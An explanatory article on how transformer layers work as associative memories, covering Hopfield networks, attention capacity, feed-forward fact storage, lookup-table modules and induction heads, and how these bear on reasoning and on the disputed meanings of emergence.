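# How reasoning could arise from associative memory in transformers, and the debate over emergent abilities

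## What associative memory, reasoning and emergence mean here

Large language models are computer programs that predict text. Their standard design is the transformer, a neural network (a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers) that passes text through a stack of similar layers. Researchers often describe these layers as associative memories, which return an item when given a cue, much as the word "Paris" may bring the Eiffel Tower to mind. This explains fairly well how a model recalls a fact, but it is harder to see how it could explain other abilities, such as solving a mathematics problem the model has not seen before.

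It is unclear how retrieval could produce reasoning. People also disagree about whether abilities like reasoning "emerge" in large models in any sense beyond larger models performing better. Both questions are hard to follow without definitions, partly because people on opposite sides use the same words for different things.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as a model that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but Jurafsky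 and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

A model learns to do this in pretraining. Developers run it over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion parameters and saw over 15 trillion tokens. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model is still doing. At each token it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and developers average this over the text. If the sentence above continues with "all", the loss at that point is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. (Cross-entropy and log-perplexity are other names for the same quantity.)

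Loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power, while scores on individual tasks change much less smoothly, according to an introduction to the subject by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Much of the argument about emergence concerns this difference.

The model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). Training tends to place the embeddings of words with similar uses close together. *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (Bottou, 2011) reprints a table from an early system that used 50 numbers per word. In the table, the nearest neighbours of "France" start with Austria, Belgium and Germany, and those of "Xbox" start with Amiga and PlayStation.

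The embeddings then go through a stack of transformer blocks, each with two parts. The attention layer lets a position in the text collect information from earlier positions. It consists of several attention heads, which work side by side and can each look for something different. The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time and sees nothing of the others. Both parts add their output to a running vector at that position, known as the residual stream:

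x becomes x + attention output, and then x becomes x + feed-forward output.

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector halfway up the stack is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers below have added. After the last block, the model compares the vector with every token in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities. Notes from the Bau Lab, which studies the insides of neural networks, describe attention as the "communication" between these streams. In a simplified picture of the prompt "The capital of Japan is", attention brings information about Japan to the final position, where the model makes its prediction, and a feed-forward layer adds what it stored about Japan's capital during training.

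### A memory made of outer products

What would it mean for a table of numbers to store that Japan goes with Tokyo? The simplest answer is decades old, and Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from it in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*. Each item to store is a pair of vectors, a key k (the cue) and a value v (the thing to recall). The outer product v kᵀ is the table that contains every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. The memory S is just the sum of these tables:

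S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

To recall something, one multiplies S by a query q, a vector that resembles the key. The result is S q.

An example with two pairs shows how this works. The key for France is (1, 0) and its value, Paris, is (3, 4). The key for Japan is (0, 1) and its value, Tokyo, is (5, 0). The outer product for France has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), and the one for Japan has the rows (0, 5) and (0, 0). Adding them gives a memory S with the rows (3, 5) and (4, 0). When S is queried with the key for France, the first row gives 3×1 + 5×0 = 3 and the second gives 4×1 + 0×0 = 4, so the memory returns (3, 4), which is exactly Paris. The key for Japan likewise returns (5, 0), which is Tokyo. A slightly altered key for France, (0.9, 0.1), returns (3.2, 3.6), which is much closer to Paris than to Tokyo.

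Recall is exact here because the two keys are orthogonal (at right angles) and have length 1. The reason shows up when one writes the readout another way:

S q = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + …

The dot product k·q measures how much a key and the query overlap. Retrieval multiplies each stored value by that overlap, so a value whose key is at right angles to the query contributes nothing.

Suppose instead that the key for Japan is (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1 but now overlaps with the key for France by 0.6. The memory has the rows (6, 4) and (4, 0), and the France query returns (6, 4), which is Paris plus 0.6 of Tokyo. The unwanted contribution from Tokyo is called interference. A system that picked the nearest stored value would still answer Paris, since the result is at a distance of 3 from Paris and 4.1 from Tokyo, but the margin is small, and every further overlapping key adds noise.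 This scheme can recall every pair exactly only if there are no more pairs than entries in a key. Interference is a concern for language because words like France and Austria tend to have similar vectors.

There is reason to think this is more than an analogy. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti et al., 2023) shows that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, produces a weighted sum of outer products much like S when it learns to link inputs to outputs. Zhong and colleagues rewrite both parts of the transformer block in the same form. In their account, attention builds a short-term memory from the text the model is processing and discards it afterwards, while the feed-forward layers hold a long-term memory written into the parameters during training.

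However, this account of associative memory is idealised. Bietti and colleagues get their precise results from a simplified transformer with fixed random embeddings, which are nearly orthogonal. They also point out that the input to a matrix in a real transformer is usually a sum of many embeddings. A query in a large model is therefore rarely a single key, and only experiments can settle how well the associative-memory account describes such a model.

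### Where a new answer could come from

For any query q, S q is a weighted sum of stored values. One lookup can return a stored value, such as Paris or Tokyo, or a blend, such as (6, 4). The blend may not have been stored itself, but it is still only a mixture of values that were. It could land near the vector for a third word that happens to be correct if training had arranged the vectors that way, but the sum alone does not ensure this.

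Reasoning seems to need more than associative memory. Here, reasoning means combining items that the model stored in training or received in its text to reach an answer that it neither stored nor received. Suppose a model has learned that Mount Fuji is in Japan and that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, but has never seen a text stating that Tokyo is the capital of the country where Mount Fuji stands. If it answers "Tokyo" when asked for that capital by combining the two facts, it is doing a very modest kind of reasoning.

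William James drew this contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He observed that much of thinking consists of one thing calling to mind another that it has accompanied before, as a dinner bell calls dinner to mind. He called this kind of thinking "only reproductive", whereas reasoning is "productive" and can cope with things the thinker has never met. He proposed that the reasoner gets from S to P through a middle term M: S is M, M is P, so S is P. In the example, Japan is the middle term.

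Two lookups in a row would connect Mount Fuji to Tokyo. The first takes Mount Fuji as its cue and returns Japan, and the second takes Japan and returns Tokyo. The residual stream can carry the first result to the second lookup, because whatever one layer retrieves stays in the running sum for later layers to use. However, the vector that comes out of the first lookup has to work as a key for the second, and the second fact has to be stored in a later layer than the first. Pretraining only trains the model to predict the next token, and the mathematics of the memory does not determine whether this training ever produces such an arrangement, or does so reliably.

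Some researchers define reasoning more broadly or more strictly. Bottou suggests "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question", which is close to the definition above but deliberately broad. It covers an engineer joining a trained character recogniser to a trained language model to read a page of text. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning much more strictly, as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. They argue that a single pass through a transformer cannot carry out such a search in general, because it has a fixed number of layers, and that a model needs to write out intermediate steps to do so. By their definition, answering the Mount Fuji question in one pass would probably not count as reasoning.

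There is a good case for the stricter definition if the aim is to judge a model's skill on hard problems. But it would exclude the simplest and best-understood examples from a study of how anything beyond lookup gets started. The looser definition is difficult to apply because it requires knowing what the model stored. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a question from a popular benchmark (a standard test for models) that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. It is classed as logic, but a model can answer it by recalling the phrase "appeal to ignorance". They add that a model whose training data included 10,000 school mathematics problems of one type may solve the next by familiarity, while a model whose data included three would have to work it out.

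Outsiders usually cannot check whether a commercial model's answer was in its training text, because the companies do not disclose that text. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) argue in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* that even for models with open data, researchers lacked a method for working out how much support a given answer had in the training text. The main reason to take small artificial models seriously is that their makers choose every fact that goes in, so they can say for certain that an answer was not among them.

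### Three senses of emergence

The word "emergence" causes more trouble than "reasoning" does, because several of its meanings sound alike.

In research on language models, "emergence" most often refers to scale. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This definition doesn't include how quickly the ability appears as models grow, although, as CSET notes, they plainly did not mean abilities that improve gradually. Later writers have tended to include suddenness in the definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes abilities that "appear suddenly" past some threshold, then reports that other researchers dispute the suddenness.

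"Emergence" can also refer to an abrupt change during training in a model whose size stays fixed. The best-known case is grokking, in which a model fits its training examples early on but only much later starts to get new examples right. A training chart follows one model from step to step, while each point on a scale chart is normally a separate model trained from the beginning. The two are easy to confuse because both show a flat stretch and then a steep rise, but a sharp rise on one does not imply a sharp rise on the other.

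The oldest of the three meanings comes from the study of complex systems, and its usual reference is *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that one could therefore reconstruct the world from them. At each level of complexity, Anderson wrote, "entirely new properties appear". The essay's first example is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, obeys the same quantum mechanics but keeps its left- or right-handed shape. Even with every fundamental law they needed, physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity.

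In this tradition, emergence does not have to be sudden. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, identify emergence by looking for a new, shorter description of the whole that still predicts its behavior, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. They explicitly say that the change need not be abrupt. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. McKenzie adds that nobody has established that discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

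People understandably confuse these meanings of emergence because Wei and colleagues trace their definition to Anderson's essay, by way of a blog post by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. A claim about test scores therefore uses the same vocabulary as a claim about levels of nature. The term also has uses beyond these three. Rogers and Luccioni find at least four in language-model research alone. One covers any property that a model shows without being explicitly trained for it. Another, more or less the opposite, covers any property that the model learned from its pretraining data.

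Many disputes about emergence depend on which definition is used. A skill that small models lack and that improves steadily as models grow meets the one-line definition of 2022, but not a definition that requires suddenness. Deciding whether it is emergent in the complex-systems sense requires looking inside the network, because a smooth curve of scores is compatible with either a compact new procedure or a growing number of memorised cases.

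## Retrieving one stored association: attention and feed-forward layers as memories

Any account of reasoning as retrieval has to start with how a transformer retrieves one stored item and how many items it can hold before they interfere with each other. Much of the mathematics for this comes from a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, 35 years before the transformer.

### From Hopfield's network to attention

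Hopfield's network has d units, each of which is either +1 or −1. A memory is a pattern of these values, and storing a set of patterns means setting the connection between unit i and unit j to

J_ij = (1/d) × (the sum of ξ_i ξ_j over all patterns),

where ξ_i is the value of unit i in a pattern. (No unit connects to itself.) This is the outer-product memory again, except that each pattern serves as both key and value. Recall starts from a damaged pattern. One unit at a time adds up the signals from all the others and switches to the sign of the total. Hopfield showed that no such switch can raise the quantity

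E(s) = −½ × (the sum of J_ij s_i s_j over all i and j),

which physicists call the energy of the state s. Apart from a constant, it equals −1/(2d) times the sum of the squared overlaps between s and the stored patterns. The network therefore runs downhill towards states that strongly resemble something in the store.

Suppose a network of four units stores only (+1, +1, −1, −1), and the cue is (+1, +1, −1, +1), with the last unit wrong. The overlap is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the energy is −4/8, or −0.5. The last unit receives a total signal of −0.75 from the others and switches to −1. This completes the pattern, raising the overlap to 4 and lowering the energy to −2. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) gives a larger demonstration, in which a network of 400 units stored 18 random patterns and recovered one of them completely after 28% of its units were flipped.

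Physicists later put the limit at about 0.138 random patterns per unit, or roughly 55 for a network of 400. Beyond that, small overlaps with the many other patterns add up to enough interference to prevent the network from recalling the right one. Even below the limit, the network can produce a new output by settling into a state that was never stored, such as the unit-by-unit majority of three stored patterns, though in a memory this counts as an error.

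In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield raised the limit by replacing the square in the energy with a steeper function, such as x³ or x⁴. They called the result a dense associative memory. Dehghani's derivation shows why steepness helps. If 100 units match one pattern perfectly, their overlap with it is 100, while their overlap with a typical unrelated pattern is about 10 or −10. With squares, flipping one unit changes the matching pattern's term by 100² − 98² = 396, which is the signal, and each unrelated pattern adds a random push of about 40. Random pushes partly cancel, so N patterns push by about 40√N, which equals the signal at around 100 patterns. With cubes, the signal is 58,808 and each push is about 1,040, so the total push equals the signal at around 3,200 patterns. Reliable recall requires considerably fewer patterns in both cases. In general, if the energy uses the power p, capacity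 grows as d to the power p − 1.

In 2017 Mete Demircigil and colleagues went further and used an exponential, which is steeper than any power. Their units were still either +1 or −1. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, adapted the exponential energy to states that are vectors of ordinary numbers. For stored patterns k₁, k₂, … and a state q, the energy is

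E(q) = −(1/β) ln(exp(β k₁·q) + exp(β k₂·q) + …) + ½ q·q + constant,

and the update that lowers it is

new q = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …, where w_i = exp(β k_i·q) / (exp(β k₁·q) + exp(β k₂·q) + …).

The rule for the weights w is the softmax function. It makes them positive and makes them add up to 1, and a larger β puts more of the weight on the best match. An attention head computes the same weights from its query and keys, with β = 1/√d, and then uses them to add up values:

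output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

The exponential in softmax reduces the interference in the earlier example, where the France query overlapped by 0.6 with Japan's key and retrieved 0.6 of Tokyo along with Paris. With β = 10, softmax gives Paris a weight of 0.982 and Tokyo 0.018, so the output is (3.04, 3.93), very close to Paris at (3, 4). With β = 1, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, so the output is a mixture of the two.

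Ramsauer and colleagues also proved that the number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with d. But the guaranteed numbers start very small, at about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and about 11 in 75 in the two settings they work out.

### How many pairs fit

A calculation by Zhong and colleagues gives more usable numbers and covers linear memory, feed-forward layers and attention together. Suppose a memory holds N pairs and the query is exactly one of the stored keys, k_i. The memory returns

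v_i κ(k_i, k_i) + (the sum of v_j κ(k_j, k_i) over all the other pairs),

where κ is the rule that turns the match between a key and a query into a weight. The term with v_i is the signal and the rest is noise. Zhong and colleagues assume that every entry of every key and value is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The noise terms then point in unrelated directions and their squared lengths add up. The relative noise, meaning the squared length of the noise divided by that of the signal, is about

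N × (the average of κ(k_j, k_i)²) / κ(k_i, k_i)².

In a linear memory κ is the dot product. A key's dot product with itself is about d, and its dot product with a random key has an average square of about d, so the relative noise is N × d/d² = N/d. A simple feed-forward layer sets negative dot products to zero, an operation that engineers call ReLU. This removes half the noise and leaves N/(2d). For softmax attention κ is exp(k·q/t), where the temperature t is 1/β. The squared signal is exp(2d/t) and the average squared weight of a random key is exp(2d/t²), so the relative noise is

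N / exp(2(t − 1)d/t²).

For keys with 64 entries and the usual temperature of √64 = 8, the exponent is 2 × 7 × 64/64 = 14. Noise therefore equals signal at 64 stored pairs for the linear memory, 128 for the ReLU layer, and e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, for softmax.

That last figure overstates what attention can retrieve. Keeping the noise to a tenth of the signal lowers the limit to 120,000 pairs. Keys in a real model are not random, and similar keys interfere with each other much more than the formula assumes. The formula also leaves out the division that makes softmax weights add up to 1, which shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. With 1.2 million pairs, the right item gets only about 0.15% of the weight, and it gets at least half only up to about 1,800 pairs. A head that searched a million items would therefore add a very weak signal to a residual stream that also carries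 a lot of other information.

Still, the gap between linear and softmax memory seems to matter in practice. Zhong and colleagues trained a small 12-layer language model with each type of attention. Merging all the heads into one, which gives longer keys, improved linear attention and made softmax attention worse, as expected if linear attention has too little capacity and softmax attention has more than it needs.

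### Attention often blends

Dehghani points out that attention matches a Hopfield network exactly only if the stored patterns serve as both keys and values. People sometimes omit this condition when they shorten the result of Ramsauer and colleagues to "attention is a Hopfield network". A transformer learns separate keys and values, which it needs to get from France to Paris. Its output is still a weighted lookup, but generally no longer a step down the energy E. An attention layer also acts only once before passing the result to a different layer, while a Hopfield network repeats its update until it settles.

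Ramsauer and colleagues show that a single update can be enough to retrieve a pattern, because the error after one update shrinks exponentially as the pattern's separation from the nearest other pattern grows. If several patterns lie close together, the update can settle on their average, and if none stands out, it settles on the average of all the patterns. They found that heads in the first layers of trained transformers mostly average over all the patterns, while heads in higher layers average over subsets. In practice, then, attention often averages several items instead of retrieving one.

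Blending stored items can also be the right approach. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) trained a single attention layer to remove the noise from a point. The prompt held 500 clean points from a random 8-dimensional flat space inside a 16-dimensional one, followed by another point with noise added. The clean version of that point was not in the prompt, so copying a stored item could not give the exact answer. After training, the layer reached the lowest possible average squared error, about 5.3, compared with 16 for leaving the noisy point unchanged. Smart and colleagues show that the layer takes one step down an energy landscape defined by the prompt, and that this works better than going all the way to a stored point.

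The layer's output was in neither its parameters nor its prompt, so it technically fits the previous section's definition of reasoning, though few people would call it that. It works because a weighted sum of points in a flat space through the origin stays in that space, but nothing comparable ensures that a weighted sum of the vectors for Paris and Tokyo represents a city.

### Facts in the feed-forward layers

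Attention can only search the text in front of it, so knowledge from training has to come from the parameters. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. Such a layer computes

v₁ ReLU(k₁·x) + v₂ ReLU(k₂·x) + …,

where x is the vector coming in. Each k is a row of the layer's first matrix and detects some pattern in x. The matching v, from the second matrix, is what the layer adds to the residual stream when that pattern is present. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, list later evidence for this view. Researchers traced the recall of facts to particular feed-forward layers, and then changed individual facts by editing those layers without retraining the model.

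The limit of 128 pairs comes from a demanding test that requires the layer to return a fairly clean copy of the value vector. A language model only has to pick the right token from a list. The noise spreads over d directions, so only about 1/d of it falls along any one candidate, and for a linear memory the noise that matters is about N/d² instead of N/d. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a d × d matrix can store roughly d² associations by this easier standard, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 64, that is on the order of 4,096 instead of 64. The proof assumes random embeddings and a different output for each input. They prove a similar result for feed-forward layers, where the number of associations also grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

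They then built an artificial task to test whether a whole transformer can do this. Each sequence contains one subject (such as a country) and one relation (such as "capital") at random positions among noise tokens, and the model has to produce the right answer at the end. They prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task perfectly if either its attention parameters or its feed-forward parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In one design, attention picks out the subject and the relation and adds their embeddings, and the feed-forward layer uses the sum to look up the answer.

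The other design uses attention alone and is more interesting for understanding reasoning, because it combines two crude lookups to pick out an answer that neither picks out alone. "France" retrieves a blend of everything the model has stored about France, including Paris and the president. "Capital" retrieves a blend of all capitals. Adding the two blends favours Paris, the only item in both. Nichani and colleagues have to assume that different relations never share an answer, because otherwise more than one item could be in both blends.

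Their experiments measured the largest set of facts each model could learn with at least 99% accuracy. Across models of many different shapes, this number grew linearly with the number of parameters. No design could do much better, because storing 1,000 facts with eight equally likely answers each takes at least 3,000 bits. The facts were random, so none could be inferred from the others, and the task measured only recall. In this setting, bigger models store more facts, with no threshold at which recall begins.

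Nichani and colleagues trained a simplified model on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers per relation, and found that the loss did not fall smoothly. It began near ln 32 (about 3.5), the loss from guessing among all 32 answers, then stayed near ln 8 (about 2.1) for a while before falling to zero. On that plateau, the model had learned to use the relation but not the subject, so it would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. The researchers call this a hallucination stage. It depends on there being many more subjects than relations. It is still unknown whether large models store facts in the same way.

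Zhong and colleagues suggest that the imprecision of feed-forward layers may be useful because it lets unrelated facts share a key. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which replacing ReLU with a sharper activation function made individual units easier to interpret, but the model did worse on the TriviaQA benchmark.

### Adding a lookup table to a language model

If transformers use part of their computation for recall, a recall method that needs less computation might leave more for other things. Cheng and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested this in January 2026 with a module named Engram. At two of the model's 30 layers, Engram uses a fixed formula (a hash) to turn the last two and the last three tokens into row numbers, then fetches those rows from a large table of learned vectors. Because different phrases can map to the same row, a gate (a number between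 0 and 1) scales the fetched vector according to how well it matches the residual stream.

The comparison was careful. Both main models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them for any one token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which split a feed-forward layer into many small ones ("experts") and run only a few of them for each token. To make room for a table of 5.7 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues removed 17 of the 72 experts that tokens could be sent to. They also trained a bigger model with a table of 18.5 billion. These are some of the scores, in percent:

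| Test | Subject | No table | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | facts about entities | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | exams in many fields | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | difficult reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
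| HumanEval | short programs | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The model with the 5.7-billion table beat the one without on every test Cheng and colleagues report, which is hard to attribute to luck. They stress that reasoning gained even more than knowledge, but the results support this less clearly. BBH rose by 5.0 points and TriviaQA by only 1.9, but C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, rose by 4.7, and both mathematics tests in the results table gained less than MMLU. (MMLU rose by 3.0. The 3.4 gain given in their abstract is for a revised version of the test.) Some of the differences are also tiny. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the model solved five more, and with the bigger table that gain shrank to one.

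They argue that this is because the table makes the network effectively deeper. An ordinary model needs several layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". In an example they reproduce from earlier work, the vector at "Wales" represents a country in layers 1 to 3, a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana only at layer 6. A table can look up the phrase in one step and free those layers for other work. They report as evidence that layer 5 of the Engram model most resembles about layer 12 of the model without a table. In a smaller model, a single table also worked best at layer 2 and less well the later they inserted it.

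This is suggestive but indirect, since a resemblance between layers does not show what the later layers do with the capacity they gain. A comparison on long texts is more convincing. Cheng and colleagues stopped training the Engram model early, when its pretraining loss matched that of the finished model without a table, so that both predicted text equally well in general. After identical extra training on long texts, the Engram model scored 87.2% at following chains of variable assignments, which takes several steps, while the model without a table scored 77.0%.

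Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in the finished model. Its scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their former level, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93%. Adding the table had raised the TriviaQA score by less than two points, but switching it off removed most of that score, most likely because facts that would otherwise be stored in the feed-forward layers had moved into the table. They focus on these two kinds of test because a model that has always had a table behaves unpredictably without it, so switching it off is weak evidence about reasoning.

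In tests on smaller models, the loss was lowest when the table held 20–25% of the spare parameters, and it rose again as more experts were removed to enlarge the table.

Others have had mixed results with similar designs. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models whose gates closed almost completely during training. After the final training stage, no gate averaged above 0.0141, and removing the memory barely affected performance. The report attributes this to phrases colliding in the same rows and to early layers that already combined neighbouring tokens. Collisions may be the weaker explanation, because Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, gave the most frequent phrases their own rows and found no consistent improvement. Low gates alone don't prove that a memory is useless. In *Lngram* (2026),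 a related design, the gates peak at only about 0.085 on a phrase like "Alexander the Great", yet *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) lists Lngram among the designs that improve quality for the same number of parameters. It also cites work on scientific reasoning in which memory helped with some inputs and hurt with others.

So a lookup table can improve reasoning in at least some models. If Cheng and colleagues are right about why, the table helps by taking over routine recall, which frees layers to do the reasoning, rather than by providing lookups that reasoning is built from.

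### Moving from one memory to the next

To build reasoning out of lookups, one retrieval has to lead to another, and a standard Hopfield network stops at the first memory it reaches. Betteti, Baggio and Zampieri (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of Sequential Retrieval in Input-Driven Hopfield Networks*, work out how a network could keep going. They give each memory a weight that changes slowly. While the network sits at one memory, that memory's weight decays from its starting value Z as Z e^(−t), and the weight of the next memory grows as κ(1 − e^(−t)), where κ is a fixed number, the gain. The current memory becomes unstable when its weight reaches 1, at time t = ln Z. By then the weight of the next memory is

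Z_next = κ(1 − 1/Z).

If the next weight, Z_next, is above 1, the network moves to the next memory and the process repeats. Otherwise its activity dies out. With a gain κ of 3 and a starting weight of 2, the weights go 2, 1.5, 1, and the activity stops. With a gain of 5, they go 2, 2.5, 3, 3.33 and on towards 3.62, and the network keeps retrieving memories indefinitely. A steady cycle requires Z_next = Z, or Z² − κZ + κ = 0, which has real solutions only if κ is at least 4. A slight change in the gain around 4 can therefore determine whether the sequence continues indefinitely or dies out.

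Betteti and colleagues present this as a theory of sequential reasoning, but their network differs greatly from a trained transformer. They set the order of the memories by hand, with a matrix that sends each memory to the next in a circle, so the network follows a sequence it did not learn. In James's terms, this is reproductive thought. The network also runs continuously with the same connections, whereas a transformer passes its input once through a fixed stack of different layers, and they did not test a transformer. Most importantly, the order does not depend on a question. Starting from Japan, a model has to retrieve Tokyo if someone asks about the capital and the yen if someone asks about the currency, but a fixed circle allows only one of these.

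## Copying a pattern from the text: induction heads

Trained transformers can pass the result of one lookup to another, and the simplest known case needs only two attention heads. If a text contains "Avada Kedavra" and later "Avada" again, the two heads together make "Kedavra" a more likely next word. A team at Anthropic described this circuit in 2021 and named the second head an induction head, by analogy with inductive reasoning, which would conclude that B will probably come after A because it did last time.

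### Two heads, two lookups

If "Avada" is a single token A and "Kedavra" is a single token B, the text reads "A B … A". Before the first attention layer, the vector at B holds B's embedding and the vector at the second A holds A's. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, these two positions share no information, so comparing them can't show that B is the token to copy. A head at the second A could easily attend to the first A, because their embeddings match, but it would then copy A.

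The circuit gets around this by first attaching to B a record of the token before it.

| Step | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head, at B | B's position | the position just before B | A, rewritten as "came after A" |
| Second head, at the second A | A | the record "came after A", now stored at B | B |

The first head attends by position, regardless of what the tokens are. It multiplies A's embedding by a matrix that changes its direction, then adds the result to the residual stream at B, so that later layers can tell "this token came after A" from "this token is A". When A appears again, the second head compares it with all such records, finds the match at B and copies B. In effect, the first head builds a key-value pair out of two neighbouring tokens, and the second head looks it up. The pair need not have occurred in training, since the same matrices work for any A and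 B.

OpenAI's GPT-2 also seems to use another two-step version of the circuit. One head at the second A finds the first A and copies its position, and a later head attends to the token after that position.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a single layer cannot do this task unless it is very large. Their proof uses a two-player game in which Alice has a string of k bits and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice may send Bob one message but does not know which bit he wants, so the message must be at least k bits long. To turn the game into a copying task, Alice writes her bits in a row. Bob puts "?" before the bit he wants and "0" before each of the others, then adds another "?" at the end. A model that copies whatever followed the earlier "?" will output the bit Bob wants.

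In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the end of the text is a weighted average over all positions, and each position's contribution depends only on its own token and place. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits without knowing Bob's symbols and send him the totals, and he can finish the calculation. With h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits per number, her message is about h × m × p bits long. But no message shorter than k bits can work, so h × m × p must grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed while p grows only with the logarithm of the length.

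### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads do far more than repeat phrases and account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use the text it is reading. They measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines 34 transformers, including small models of one to six layers, with and without feed-forward layers, and a series running from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To find induction heads, the researchers gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time and raised that token's probability. Because the sequences were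 random, a head could not pass this test by recalling a familiar phrase.

In models with more than one layer, the drop in loss from position 50 to position 500 was below 0.15 at first. Between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training, the drop rose sharply to about 0.4 and stayed there. A drop of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period, which for the large models came only 1–2% of the way through training. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

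The models' new mistakes also seemed to come from induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the recurring phrase "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues then tested whether the heads caused the jump. In some small models they replaced each key with a learned mixture of that token's key and the previous token's key:

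new k_j = a k_j + (1 − a) k_{j−1}, with a between 0 and 1.

This builds the first lookup into the model. One-layer models, which otherwise never made the jump, now did, and two-layer models made it earlier. The researchers also removed heads from trained models, one at a time. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They considered the same test only suggestive for small models with feed-forward layers, because attention and feed-forward layers can interact.

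Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is much weaker for large models, for which they had no ablations and at most 15 snapshots of each model's training. They also raise a rival explanation that matters for the origins of reasoning. Models may first learn to pass results between layers at this point in training, in which case induction heads would be only one of several two-step circuits to form then.

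For large models, the evidence consisted only of examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the strict definition also attended to the matching word in an earlier sentence in another language. Another handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines in the same category. This is what one would expect of an associative memory that can match keys that are similar rather than identical.

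Whether the jump counts as emergence depends on whether the term refers to change during training or change with model size. The jump is abrupt during training, but the only size threshold is between one layer and two. Beyond that, the measure is almost flat, at about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts every token better, but it gains most of that advantage within the first ten tokens of a text.

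### The circuit as three sums of outer products

*Birth of a Transformer* explains how training could produce this circuit. Bietti and colleagues generated artificial texts from 65 characters. Most characters followed one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare, which a model can memorise. But each text also had a few trigger characters, each always followed by the same partner, and the partners changed from text to text. A two-layer model with one head per layer predicted these partners correctly over 99% of the time, against about 55% for a one-layer model. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) compares the pairs to the words "neural network" in writing about machine learning, and notes that text without such pairs often lacks the consistent repetition that induction heads need to form.

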